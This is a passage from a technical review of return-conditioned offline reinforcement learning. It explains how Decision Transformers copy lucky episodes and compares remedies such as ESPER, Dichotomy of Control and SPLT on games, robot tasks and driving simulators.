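The subtraction that Xu and colleagues proposed uses those losses. The better arm has 50% of the weight under the command 1 and 1.2% under the command 0. Subtracting the second weight from the first gives a positive difference for the better arm and a negative one for the worse arm, so the corrected policy always picks the better arm. This works for any two arms whose rewards are only 0 or 1, provided that one is better and the data policy has tried both, because an arm's difference is positive exactly when it wins more often than the data policy does overall.

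The even split also comes from a single round of training. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds of imitating success approach the best action the original data policy ever tried. By their formula, the average in this bandit at a *p* of 0.1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.82 and then to 0.89. But each round needs fresh episodes from the newest policy, which a fixed set of records cannot supply.

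## Connect Four and 2048

Each episode of the gambling task and the bandits was a single choice, so one could list the actions and compare their averages. Most tasks involve many decisions, and luck can affect any of them. Paster and colleagues therefore also tested return-conditioned policies on two longer tasks, the board game Connect Four and the number puzzle 2048.

Both games give their only reward at the end, so the remaining target return for an agent commanded to win stays the same from the first move to the last, however badly the game is going.

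Apart from an occasional draw in Connect Four, the agent either wins or loses. An agent that wins more often has a higher average return, and nobody would choose to win less often for steadier results. These games can therefore be used to test whether an agent counts on luck, but not whether it is indifferent to variance.

### A shortcut in Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each piece falls to the lowest free place in its column, and the first player to get four in a row in any direction wins. The player who starts can always win with the right moves.

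In Paster and colleagues' version, the opponent plays optimally, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column. The agent can therefore win by playing soundly or by stacking its pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent doesn't block the fourth. If the opponent does block, the agent has wasted three moves against a player that makes no mistakes elsewhere. The column then has only two free places, so the agent can't start a new stack of four there.

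The data contain 1 million steps. Half come from a near-optimal player and half from a player that only stacks.

A rough estimate shows how often a policy trained on these records should gamble. Assume that sound play always wins, that stacking wins a fifth of the time, and that each player supplied half the games. A thousand games would then look like this:

| Recorded player | Games | Won | Lost |
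|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Stacking | 500 | 100 | 400 |

One in six winning games is a stacking game, so a policy commanded to win should open in the rightmost column about one time in six. Nearly all the recorded games with that opening are stacking games, so the policy will then keep stacking. Overall it should win about 87% of its games, which is better than the 60% in the data but worse than the near-optimal player.

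The true share of stacking games may be higher, because each player may have supplied half the steps rather than half the games. A successful stack takes only four moves, while a sound win against a good defence can take about twenty, so an equal split of steps would include more stacking games than sound ones. If stacking games were half as long on average, two in seven winning games would be stacking games under that split.

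Lowering the command doesn't help here, because a lower command would mean a draw or a loss. Commanding a win is also reasonable, since sound play almost guarantees one, much as the safe action in the gambling task always achieved the commanded return of 1.

Always taking the most likely move should prevent the gamble, because the sound opening is five times as likely as the stacking one. This would make things worse only if stacking games outnumbered sound games by more than five to one.

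### The scores in Connect Four

ESPER, which trains on estimated average returns, scored 0.99, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80, and CQL scored 0.61. A plain neural network trained to follow the same kind of command as the Decision Transformer scored 0.24.

The Decision Transformer's result fits the rough estimate, which gives a score of 0.87 if a loss counts as 0 and 0.73 if it counts as −1. The plain network's result is much harder to explain. Perfect training on the same records would give both networks the same policy, and in the gambling task their scores were almost equal. The large gap here suggests that the lucky stacking games don't account for all of the plain network's losses. It may also have played the sound games badly.

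The paper is also inconsistent about how well return conditioning did. Paster and colleagues write in the text that the return-conditioned agent gets no more than 0.2, but their table gives the Decision Transformer 0.80. The 0.2 may refer to the plain network, since it is close to that network's 0.24.

*Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) also lists 0.8 for the Decision Transformer on the same task and reports 0.99 for a new method. But its CQL and ESPER scores also match the earlier table, so it probably repeats the old results and doesn't settle the question.

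The discrepancy affects the comparison with CQL, because the Decision Transformer is clearly ahead of CQL at 0.80 but would be far behind at 0.2.

CQL's score is surprisingly low. A method that estimated the averages correctly would value the stacking opening at a fifth of a win and the sound opening at nearly a full win, so it would never stack. But CQL estimates the value of each position from its estimate for the next one, so errors can build up over the twenty moves that may separate the opening from the reward.

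Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, give some evidence that CQL performs much worse when rewards come late. They took four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots and moved all the reward in each episode to the last step. CQL averaged 13.4 on the altered data, down from about 86 on the originals. The Decision Transformer averaged 88.0, about the same as before. So CQL may have lost at Connect Four for reasons that have little to do with gambling, and its score there is weak evidence about how value-based methods handle luck.

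### Opponents that can slip on any move

The opponent in this version has a single weak spot, which makes the gamble easy to recognise. Tang and colleagues also used Connect Four, but their opponents could make a mistake anywhere on the board. They took a program that can find the perfect move in any position and replaced a fixed share of its moves with random ones. They call a player that moves at random 10% of the time "90% optimal".

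The training data combined two sets of games. In one, the agent's side was 30% optimal and its opponent 50%, while in the other both were 90% optimal. The near-optimal games were meant to rule out the possibility that earlier results were poor because the Decision Transformer had too few long winning games to copy.

In the test, the agent always moved first and was conditioned on winning. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The last column shows results for the method Tang and colleagues propose, which trains on the return an action achieves against the opponent's most damaging replies.

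| Opponent in the test | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% optimal | −1 | −0.98 | −1 |

The agent moved first, so perfect play would have scored 1 in every row. The Decision Transformer lost more often than it won against every opponent except the weakest. Many of the recorded wins presumably depended on an opponent's blunder, and a policy that copies the winner's moves will do badly when the opponent doesn't make that mistake.

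ESPER did better, but it also had a losing record against the 70% opponent. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a change of opponent. ESPER's averages include the mistakes the recorded opponents made, so they are too high for an opponent that makes fewer. An estimate that averages out luck against the old opponent can therefore still depend on luck against a new one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 70% opponent is weaker than the 90% opponents in half of the training mixture. The recorded players on the agent's side also made many random moves, and a policy trained on their games will learn some of them. This probably explains why even the worst-case method lost every game in the bottom row, since a perfect opponent exploits any mistake, including those unrelated to luck.

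Worst-case training can also hurt performance. At its most cautious setting, Tang and colleagues' method did worse against an opponent that moved at random half the time, which they attributed to excessive caution. An agent that expects such an opponent to blunder as often as it really does isn't relying on luck.

### Luck over a whole game of 2048

In 2048, the player slides all the numbered tiles on a four-by-four board in one direction each move. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one with double the value. A new tile, either a 2 or a 4, then appears in a random empty square. In the version Paster and colleagues used, the agent receives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile, which ends the game. Otherwise the return is 0.

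Each new tile adds only 2 or 4 to the total on the board, so a win takes at least about thirty moves, and about sixty if nearly all the new tiles are 2s. Chance plays a part after every move, since a badly placed tile can block a merge the player spent several moves preparing, and a well-placed one can make up for careless play.

The data contain 5 million steps from two players: one that moved at random and an expert trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. Gao and colleagues counted 54,826 games, averaging about 91 moves each. The players won 29,085 of them, or 53%.

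Paster and colleagues report scores of 0.57 for the Decision Transformer, 0.70 for CQL and 0.81 for ESPER. A win returns 1 and a loss 0, so the Decision Transformer won 57% of its games. That is hardly better than the 53% win rate in the recorded games, even though many of the recorded games came from a player that moved at random.

Gao and colleagues' method, trained on the same data, made the 128 tile in 100% of its test games, so the random tiles rarely make a game unwinnable. The method conditions on an estimate of how much better each move is than the average move from that position. For this test, the estimates assumed that the recorded players would make all the later moves, so the method didn't need records of perfect play. The records therefore contained enough information to win almost every time.

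In the same experiment, the Decision Transformer again learned a poor policy, and so did an imitator trained on the tenth of the games with the highest returns. More than half the games have the highest return, 1, so choosing a tenth by return just picks some of the wins, which can't be any more skilful than the other wins.

### Why winning games are poor guides in 2048

Conditioning on a win does so little in 2048 because a single move rarely decides the game. Suppose that in some position a good move leads to a win 90% of the time and a careless move 80% of the time, and that the recorded players made each move equally often. Among the winning games that passed through this position, the share with the careless move is

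0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 47%

A policy conditioned on winning would therefore make the careless move 47% of the time, compared with 50% for the recorded players. In the Connect Four estimate, conditioning on a win cut the share of stacking from a half to a sixth, because stacking usually loses. So a return-conditioned policy filters out an obviously bad gamble better than a small mistake. A single small mistake does little harm, but the policy has dozens of chances to make one in a game of 2048.

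This also changes how well the simple precautions work. Always taking the most likely move would select the good move in the example, but only by a margin of nine to eight. If the recorded players had made the careless move 15% more often than the good one, the careless move would be more likely after conditioning, and the policy would make it every time. The sound opening in Connect Four had a much larger margin of five to one.

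The 2048 data has no obvious set of games to remove. In Connect Four, an operator who noticed the gamble could remove it by deleting every game in which the player stacked its first pieces in the rightmost column, and the sound games would be untouched. In 2048, even the expert's wins may include a few careless moves that worked out only because of lucky tiles, and the random player's wins contain a great many. To separate the good moves from the careless ones, the operator would need to know how often each move leads to a win, which is what a value-based method tries to estimate.

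Anyone inspecting the trained policy faces the same difficulty. A stack of pieces on the right is easy to spot in Connect Four, but a slightly careless move in 2048 looks like ordinary play. The inspector might see only a disappointing win rate and conclude that the network needed more training.

### Twenty times as much data

To test whether more data would help, Paster and colleagues trained ESPER and the return-conditioned agent on subsets ranging from 5% of the data to all of it. The smallest 2048 subset had 250,000 steps, or roughly 2,700 games. ESPER improved with more data, but the return-conditioned agent did not.

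As in the gambling task, adding more games does not change the proportions of skilful and lucky wins, and the network apparently learned those proportions about as well from the smallest dataset as from larger ones. ESPER, by contrast, estimates averages, and its estimates become more accurate with more games.

Paster and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't solve the problem. Their experiment varied only the amount of data, but a larger network probably wouldn't help much either, since it would be trained to reduce the same error. Extra games would help if they all came from the expert, because a smaller share of the recorded wins would then contain random moves.

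## Slippery grids, noisy robots and traffic

In FrozenLake, chance affects the agent's move itself, whereas in Connect Four and 2048 it comes in after the move, through an opponent's mistake or a badly placed tile. The agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice towards a goal, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole. The return is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. With probability *p* the agent moves in its chosen direction, and otherwise it slips to one side or the other with equal probability.

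Yang and colleagues used a player that had learned on ice with *p* = 1/3, where its average return was 0.7. They collected 100 episodes from it at each level of slipperiness, replacing its moves with random ones at rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They tested each trained policy on ice as slippery as the ice in its training data. They always gave the Decision Transformer the command 1. The only other possible return is 0, so this task has no moderate command.

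When the rate of random moves was 0.3, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control, which conditions only on what the agent's actions determine. At 0.5, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 0.7, the Decision Transformer did little better than a plain imitator, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

A small calculation suggests why the quality of the data matters so much. Suppose that in some square the trained player's move leads to the goal six times for every five times that another move does. A random move matches the trained player's choice one time in four, so the records contain these shares of its move:

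| Rate of random moves | Share in all records | Share in records that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 47.5% | 52.1% |

Conditioning on success adds only three to five percentage points in each row. With good data this hardly matters, because plain imitation already produces mostly good moves. With the worst data, the policy still chooses a different move from the trained player nearly half the time. Odds as close as six to five are plausible on very slippery ice, because a wrong move often slides the agent to the right square. When *p* is 1/3, any two different moves share two of their three equally likely results.

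A hundred episodes is also very little data, and few of them can have reached the goal when most moves were random. This may explain some of the Decision Transformer's weakness, but not all of it, because Dichotomy of Control learned a better policy from the same episodes.

### Robots with noisy movements

Srivastava and colleagues suggested that mild randomness does little harm, because the agent sees where it has ended up and can correct its course. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this on simulated robots: a robot arm (Reacher), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a humanoid. They added random noise to the robots' actions, both while recording the data and while testing.

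The standard deviation of the noise at step *t* was σ × (1 − e^(−0.01t)) × sin(t), with σ between 0 and 1. The middle factor starts at zero and reaches 0.63 by step 100 and 0.95 by step 300. It reaches only 0.39 for the arm, whose episodes last 50 steps, while the other robots run for up to 1,000 steps.

In a fifth task, a four-legged robot in a maze, the noise affected the rewards rather than the movements. At each step, there was a one in ten chance that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the reward. Over 1,000 steps, about a hundred of these additions give the return a standard deviation of 1. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, a run that never reaches it still has a return of 1 or more about 16% of the time. A return close to the commanded value of 1 is therefore only about 1.65 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

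Dichotomy of Control generally did better than the Decision Transformer on these tasks. The gap was larger on the runner and the humanoid, which Yang and colleagues count among the harder robots. A fall ends the episode for the hopper and the humanoid but not for the runner, so early termination alone doesn't explain the size of the gap.

The four robots with noisy actions are a fairly easy test of learning from luck. A single trained controller produced all the episodes for each robot, so the episodes differed mainly in their noise. A policy that copies the luckiest ones is still copying a competent controller. The data included no strategy like that of the player who only stacked pieces in the rightmost column.

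*GCHR* (2025) reports that methods trained only to imitate their own successes were highly sensitive to action noise when a robot arm had to push an object to a chosen place. These methods are given a target position instead of a return, so return-conditioned policies aren't the only ones with this weakness.

### Decision Transformers, CQL and plain imitation

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison on tasks of this kind in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, training each method on walking robots and on robot arms that handle objects. The walking scores below use the usual scale, where 100 is expert performance, and the arm scores are percentage success rates.

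| Task and data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Walking, all reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Arm, machine-made records, reward at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Arm, records from a skilled human | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |

On the walking robots, CQL did best when rewards came throughout the episode, and the Decision Transformer did best when they came at the end. On the robot arms trained on machine-generated data, the Decision Transformer did best with both kinds of reward. With rewards throughout, it succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for CQL. Plain imitation did best on human demonstrations. The tasks are deterministic, so luck had little effect on these results.

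Bhargava and colleagues studied randomness by disturbing the actions of their already trained walking policies during testing. When the disturbances were small and affected a quarter of the steps, and the training data included expert episodes, all three methods lost about the same share of their scores. When the disturbances were twice as large and affected half the steps, and the data was poorer, CQL held up best. They conclude that CQL is preferable when randomness is high and the data is also of low quality.

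The experiment measured how well a trained policy recovers from being pushed. The training data came from the undisturbed simulator, so it contained no episodes that went well because of a lucky push, and the experiment can't show that the Decision Transformer copied luck. Yang and colleagues' FrozenLake experiment is better evidence on learning from lucky episodes, since chance affected both the training data and the test.

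Bhargava and colleagues also call the Decision Transformer a "risk-averse option". They mean that someone choosing a method can expect steadier scores from it than from CQL. But a policy that scores consistently across training runs can still take risky actions in every episode.

In July 2025, Omori, Dong and Ross, in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the late-reward experiments with a simpler method, an imitator trained only on successful episodes or on the tenth with the highest returns. It averaged 78.2 on the walking robots, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and 89% on the arm tasks, against 86%. It also trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues list randomness as a known weakness of the Decision Transformer but didn't test it, and their imitator is no better protected against luck.

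### A car that might brake

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) begins with a choice between two actions. One returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other returns 6 or 4 with equal probability. A policy commanded to get 10 always takes the first action, which averages 0, although the second averages 5. Commanding a return of 6 or 4 would fix this, since only the second action ever produced those returns.

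Their car-following test is a slightly more realistic version. The agent's car drives behind another on a straight road for ten seconds, earning a point per metre and losing 100 points if it crashes. Half the time the car in front speeds up and stays ahead, and half the time it brakes at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. The agent can't tell beforehand which will happen, and it can't brake hard because the simulation limits its acceleration and braking to one metre per second squared.

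Villaflor and colleagues recorded about 100,000 steps from rule-based drivers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, including some that crashed. They ran each trained method 100 times with each of three random seeds:

| Driver | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as command | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best driver's average as command | 68.9 | 100% |
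| Decision Transformer, command tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

Given the highest target return, the policy crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest recorded returns came from runs in which the road stayed clear, so the policy drove as though the other car would always speed up. A clear run at top speed returns almost 100, so the average return of 28.5 implies that a crash returned roughly −40, which is the reward for about 60 metres of driving minus the crash penalty.

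The moderate command removed the crashes, probably because no reckless run ended with a middling return. An aggressive driver either crashed or avoided a crash and got a high return, so records with a return near 79 would have come from more careful drivers. The same thing happened in the bandit where the gamble never returned 0.9, but not in the three-action task, where the small gamble could also return 1.

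The moderate command also made the car slower than necessary when the road was clear. Tuning the command recovered about half of the lost return, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value "quite arbitrary" and expected it to be hard to choose in more complex settings. Finding that value also required running the car, and if those trials happen on a real road, they defeat much of the purpose of learning from recorded data.

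Some operators want a command they can adjust. In the traffic-signal system of *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), a dispatcher sets a high command to clear a fast route for an ambulance and a low one to limit the disruption to other traffic. At extreme commands, the remaining target drifted outside the range of the training data in fewer than 2% of episodes. A command can therefore express a useful preference, but wanting a faster route for an ambulance is different from being willing to gamble on one.

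### Separating the plan from the response

Villaflor and colleagues blame the crashes on treating the agent's actions and the world's responses as one sequence. The Trajectory Transformer, a related method, has the same fault. It predicts sequences of actions and states and searches for the one with the highest return, so in effect it chooses the other car's behaviour along with the agent's own. With aggressive search settings, it crashed in about 8% of the car-following runs.

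Their alternative, SPLT, learns one model that generates possible plans for the agent's car, such as following closely or keeping a distance, and another that generates possible responses from the world, such as braking or speeding up. Each model has at most 16 settings, so the program can try up to 256 combinations. It predicts the return for each combination and picks the plan with the best worst-case return. The car carries out the plan's first action, and the program plans again at the next step.

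In the two-action example, the worst cases are −10 and 4, so SPLT would pick the better action. On the car-following test, it averaged 78.5 without a crash, nearly matching the best recorded driver. SPLT replans at every step, so the car can hold back while braking is still possible and speed up once the road is clear.

Planning for the worst deals with both faults, though crudely. The program ignores good luck altogether, and it avoids strategies with widely varying returns when one possible result is very bad. Suppose the car in front braked in only one run out of twenty, and a careful driver returned 90 when the road was clear and 67 when the other car braked. Tailgating would average about 93 and careful driving about 89. A method that estimated both averages perfectly would always tailgate, and so crash in one run out of twenty, whereas SPLT would keep its distance.

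But SPLT gives an unlikely danger the same weight as a likely one if its world model generates both. It also depends on separating plans cleanly from responses. Yang and colleagues object that the codes it learns from recorded episodes can still contain information about chance events, which a policy can't reproduce.

### Driving through simulated towns

Villaflor and colleagues next used CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic lights and other vehicles. They trained on one town and tested in another with dense traffic. They also ran a harder set of routes with lane changes and motorways. They added Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), another value-based method, to the comparison.

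| Driver | Success rate in the new town | Collisions per km on the harder routes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest command | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned command | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| SPLT | 96.3% | 1.9 |
| IQL | 99.0% | 2.1 |
| Plain imitation | 95.3% | 4.6 |

The harm from a high command is much harder to detect here. In the new town, the Decision Transformer's success rate under the highest command had a standard deviation of seven points over three seeds, which is larger than the gap to the tuned version. On the harder routes, the Decision Transformer had slightly fewer collisions than SPLT. One likely reason is that the recorded drivers were autopilots that succeeded on about 95% of routes in the training town, so the data contained few reckless drives to copy.

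IQL had the highest success rate in the new town and was also the fastest, so a method that estimates averages can drive well among unpredictable cars. However, IQL's lead disappeared on the harder routes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison in CARLA, using 30 hours of autopilot data. The scores below are from a town that wasn't in the training data. A higher infraction score means fewer offences and collisions, and the driving score combines several measures, including safety and progress.

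| Method | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 47.6 | 81.8% | 47.3 |
| CQL | 50.7 | 78.7% | 57.7 |
| ESPER | 51.2 | 84.7% | 46.9 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 54.4 | 84.0% | 51.5 |
| SPLT | 56.4 | 48.2% | 70.7 |
| UNREST | 62.9 | 90.0% | 62.9 |

SPLT drove most safely but completed less than half of each route on average, because it stood still in many situations. In Villaflor and colleagues' own tests on the harder routes, it had completed 95%, so its caution depends heavily on the training data and the roads. ESPER, which had solved the gambling task perfectly, committed about as many infractions as the Decision Transformer. Li and colleagues suggest that its training works poorly for long, complicated drives.

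The paper's own method, UNREST, measures how much the latest change in traffic alters the predicted return. Where the effect is large, such as on the approach to a traffic light that may change, training replaces the target with a blank and the network imitates the recorded driver. Elsewhere, the target covers only the rewards up to the next uncertain moment, which leaves out most of the luck that comes later. UNREST switches between these two modes in the same way when the car is driving.

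The switch is a sensible way to limit the damage, and removing it made the driving scores considerably worse. But safety then depends on the recorded driver, because the policy copies that driver's habits where the road is most dangerous. That works if the driver is a careful autopilot, but imitating the data from the three-action task, which is mostly gambling, would reproduce the gambling.

### A roundabout in 2025

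The Decision Transformer beat CQL by a wide margin in a newer driving test. In *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-lane roundabout with a random number of other vehicles, which varied in speed and driving habits. They recorded 5,400 expert drives by a planning program that searches ahead.

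| Method | Collisions | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 49% | 14% |
| Plain imitation | 41.25% | 0% |
| Decision Transformer | 6% | 94% |
| Uncertainty-weighted version | 1.25% | 98.75% |

Random traffic alone evidently isn't enough to make a return-conditioned policy fail. The data came from a near-optimal driver, so most high returns reflected good driving, much as in FrozenLake with the fewest random moves. CQL's result also shows that a value-based method isn't always safer when learning from a fixed dataset.

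The weighted version first trains one network and measures how uncertain its prediction of the next action is in each situation. It then trains a second network with more weight on the situations where those predictions were uncertain. The weights don't change which policy has the lowest training error in any given situation, so a perfectly trained network would copy the same lucky actions with or without them. The fall in collisions from 6% to 1.25% is useful progress on safety, but it probably comes from better learning of rare situations rather than from copying fewer lucky actions.

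Zhang and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic, a method that learned by practising in the simulator instead of from records. It often waited too long at the entrance, but it crashed in only 1.5% of runs. Its average return was 20.66. The Decision Transformer averaged 20.88, but it crashed four times as often and its returns varied twice as much. An agent that compared only the averages would have almost no reason to prefer the method that crashed less.

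## Conditioning on what the agent controls instead of the return

Replacing the recorded return with a label that depends only on the agent's behaviour can stop a policy from copying lucky episodes. Paster and colleagues worked out which labels a policy can reliably reproduce, and their method, ESPER, learns such labels from the recorded episodes.

### Which goals a policy can reach every time

Their theorem applies to any goal that occurs in the data, such as a return or a final position. It assumes perfect training on unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history of the episode. Such a policy reaches the goal every time if and only if, at every step,

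P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

Learning that an episode reached the goal must tell us nothing about the environment's chance events beyond what we already know from the history, which includes the agent's latest action.

In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test because the small gamble wins half the time but won in every record with that return. The goal "play the small gamble" passes because knowing that someone played it leaves the odds of winning at one half. A return can also pass, as 0.9 does in the bandit where only the certain arm ever produced it.

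In the proof, the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Training matches the action probabilities to those in the recorded episodes that reached the goal. If the condition holds, the response probabilities also match, so running the policy produces the same mix of episodes, all of which reach the goal.

A goal the agent can reach reliably may still be a bad one. For example, the agent can reliably "play the big gamble", but doing so returns −5 on average. The agent still needs some way to tell which behaviour is worth copying.

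### ESPER's three stages

In the first stage, a grouping network reads each recorded episode and assigns it to one of a limited number of groups, eight in the gambling task. A second network predicts the agent's actions from the state and the group, and a third predicts the next state from the history and the group. Training is adversarial because the third network is trained to predict the next state accurately, while the grouping network is trained to choose groups that make the next state harder to predict and the actions easier to predict.

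In the gambling task, the best solution is to group episodes by action, which doesn't help the state predictor because it already receives the action. Grouping by wins and losses would reduce the state predictor's average negative log-likelihood on a gamble from 0.69 to zero, so training penalizes this grouping. Putting every episode in one group would also hide the outcomes, but then the action predictor couldn't tell the three actions apart.

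The second stage averages the returns in each group, which gives 1 for the safe action, −2.5 for the small gamble and −5 for the big one. The third stage trains an ordinary conditioned policy on these averages instead of the recorded returns. The hundred lucky wins on the small gamble are now labeled −2.5, and a policy given the command 1 always takes the safe action.

The labels also show which commands are realistic. No episode is labelled 5 any more, so an operator can see that an average return of 5 isn't achievable. Paster and colleagues report that the average return was often close to the command, which matters when an operator can't test different commands in the real environment. In the game 2048, they could set the win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

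They also checked that the grouping caused the improvement. They trained several versions on the gambling task with different settings, and the versions whose groups helped the state predictor scored worse.

Conditioning on what the agent controls does little harm to performance in deterministic environments, where there is no luck to remove. The state predictor can already be perfect there, so each episode can have its own group and keep its original return. Over nine datasets of simulated robots, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7.

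### What can go wrong with ESPER

ESPER needs a good model of the environment. If the state predictor is too weak to use the information in the groups, the grouping network can separate wins from losses, and the policy goes back to imitating lucky outcomes. Paster and colleagues acknowledge this and add that adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that the same data allow many different groupings, so results can vary between runs. These problems may partly explain why ESPER did so much worse in simulated towns than in the gambling task.

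The first version of the theorem also wrongly allowed policies that depend only on the current state, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. An agent makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1, and the first choice doesn't affect the state in which it makes the second. Episodes 00 and 11 form one group, and 01 and 10 form another. Nothing in the environment is random, so the condition on chance holds. But a memoryless policy trained on the first group learns to pick 0 or 1 with equal probability both times, so half its episodes belong to the second group.

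Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy with memory and a condition that uses the whole history. They report that policies without memory still work well in practice. One reason may be that a memoryless policy can match a group's average return without reproducing its episodes. In the counterexample, this happens for the group {00, 11} if each choice earns its own reward, whatever the rewards are.

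Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER does not account for random rewards, since its condition covers only the next state. However, the grouping network in the published pseudocode receives states and actions but no rewards, so luck that appears only in the reward can't directly affect the groups.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that, in practice, the remaining target may not match any label from training. Suppose a first step pays 0 or 10 with equal probability and a second step always pays 3. The label is 8 at the start and 3 at the second step. If the program subtracts actual rewards as usual, the remaining target at the second step is 8 or −2, not the label of 3. This problem couldn't show up in Connect Four, 2048 or the gambling task, because they give no reward before the end.

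### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned summary of what happens later in the episode. In their experiments other than the bandit, a network takes up to 20 future steps as input and compresses them into this summary, which is a list of numbers. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the history and this summary.

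Without a penalty, the network would encode luck in the summary, so training penalizes mutual information between the summary and the next reward or state, given the history and the action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if they are independent. If the small gamble is a fair coin toss, a summary meaning "plays the small gamble" has no mutual information with the outcome, while one meaning "plays the small gamble and wins" has one bit because it specifies the result of the toss.

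To estimate this quantity, another network learns to use the summary to distinguish the real reward and next state from random ones. Training penalizes the summary for making this easier. Because the networks are again trained against each other, this method probably shares some of ESPER's instability.

An older approach limits all the information in the summary, whether it concerns actions or chance. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a strict limit also removes the differences between behaviours, while a loose one also keeps information about luck.

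They prove that a second estimate, the average return of the recorded episodes with a given summary, equals the policy's true expected return when it runs with that summary. The proof assumes that the data reflect the environment's true probabilities, that the networks make no errors and that the mutual information is exactly zero. Actual training only penalizes mutual information, so some luck may remain.

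When an episode starts, the program samples summaries that are plausible for the starting state, estimates the expected return of each, and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate, so the operator doesn't set a return. This method can miss good behaviour that is rare in the data. If good behaviour makes up 1% of the records, a hundred samples will contain no example of it about 37% of the time.

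Choosing the highest estimate can also favor lucky outcomes again when data are scarce. Suppose a summary matches only two recorded episodes, both plays of the small gamble. There is a one in four chance that both won, in which case the estimate is 1 instead of −2.5. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes perfect estimates.

### Equal averages, unequal risks

Both methods can stop an agent from relying on luck, but neither makes it account for variance. In the courier example, the level crossing might instead allow 55 parcels when the barrier is up, 30 when a passenger train is due and 5 behind a goods train. It would then average 30 parcels, the same as the ring road, so ESPER would label every morning 30, whichever road the courier took.

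With the command 30, the repaired policy uses each road half the time, as the original courier did. An ordinary return-conditioned policy with the same command would use the crossing on only a quarter of mornings, so the repair doubles the number of trips over it. The repaired policy's average is exactly what the operator commanded, but on one morning in six it delivers only 5 parcels.

The difference is more serious if the bad outcome is an accident. Suppose the crossing returns 31 on 99 mornings out of 100, and on the other a train wrecks the van, for a return of −69. The average is still 30. With the command 30, the ordinary policy never uses the crossing, because no trip over it returned 30. ESPER's policy uses it half the time and wrecks the van about once in 200 mornings. The ordinary policy isn't safe in general either, because with the command 31 it would use the crossing every morning.

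Yang and colleagues criticize ESPER for merging different behaviours that have the same average return. Their summaries can distinguish the two roads, but the program still ranks the roads by estimated average return. With 150 recorded trips over the crossing, there is a 56% chance that the data contain at most one wreck. In that case, the crossing appears slightly better than the ring road, and the policy uses it every morning.

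Yang and colleagues prove that, for a policy with memory, the distribution of episodes matches that of the recorded episodes with the same summary, so the spread of returns matches as well as the average. An operator could therefore choose more carefully by ranking the summaries by their worst recorded results, which would rule out the crossing whenever the data contained a wreck. ESPER would allow the same ranking if it kept its groups separate instead of replacing them with averages. Neither paper uses such a ranking, and no ranking can account for an accident that the data don't contain.

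### Adding a critic

A critic is a network that estimates the expected return of an action, as value-based methods do. In the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, the critic predicts both the average and the spread of an action's returns. The policy still learns to imitate the recorded actions, but training adds a second penalty when the expected return of its proposed action differs from the target. This penalty divides the difference by the spread, then squares the result.

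The division matters in the gambling task. The table uses the standard deviation as the spread, sets it to a small value of 0.5 for the safe action to avoid dividing by zero, and omits a constant factor.

| Action | Average | Spread | Penalty at command 1 | Penalty at command 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Small gamble | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Big gamble | −5 | 10 | 0.36 | 1 |

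The penalty correctly favours the safe action when the command is 1, but it favours the big gamble when the command is 5, because a wide spread makes the same shortfall count for less. This critic models how volatile each action is, but uses that information in a way that can encourage gambling.

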